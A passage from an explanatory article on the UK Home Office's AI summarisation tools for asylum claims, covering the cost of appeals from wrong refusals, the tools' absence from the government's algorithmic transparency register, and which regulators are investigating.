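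Appeals are slow, and each costs about £4,000, according to a figure from The Times that the barristers quote. If bad summaries led to 20 wrong refusals per thousand claims, as in the earlier illustration, and all 20 applicants appealed, the appeals would cost £80,000. ACS would have saved about 380 hours on those thousand claims, so each hour would have to be worth about £210 to break even. The real number of wrong refusals is unknown, but even a fairly small number could cancel out the savings.

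Showing applicants the summary before the decision would catch some of these errors much more cheaply. The Home Office could send it with the interview record and allow a few days for a reply, although applicants would need it in a language they can read. Some would dispute harmless wording, which would take up part of the time saved.

### What the public and applicants know

People outside the procedure can't look the tools up either. The government keeps a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which departments explain how and why they use algorithmic tools. When the barristers wrote their opinion, the register listed one Home Office tool, which sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The department refused a request to say whether it would add ACS and APS, saying that answering this and other questions would take too much work. In October it still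 wasn't planning to list them. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Wired that the two tools are among 11 high-risk systems her team has found in use across government but missing from the register.

The demands in the British dispute come from campaigners, lawyers and MPs, and applicants can hardly have a view on a tool nobody has told them about. The Open Rights Group wants both tools suspended, while its barristers would accept them with better safeguards. An applicant who has waited two years might prefer a faster decision that uses a summary they can check, or might not want a machine involved at all. The applicants in Germany who sued over phone searches clearly wanted the searches stopped, but they may not be typical. The Home Office could ask a sample of applicants for their views after their interviews, once it has explained what the tool does.

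### Whether anyone is investigating

Applicants who can't see a tool's output depend on someone with the power to inspect it. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had not opened an inquiry into the two tools by late October 2026. The inspectorate told Wired that it was aware of concerns about AI but couldn't confirm any of the following year's topics before publishing its plan.

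According to Bot Mutiny, the Information Commission has begun a narrower investigation into the Home Office's refusal to tell the Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. The group and the Public Law Project have also sent the regulator their wider findings. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of their use since launch.
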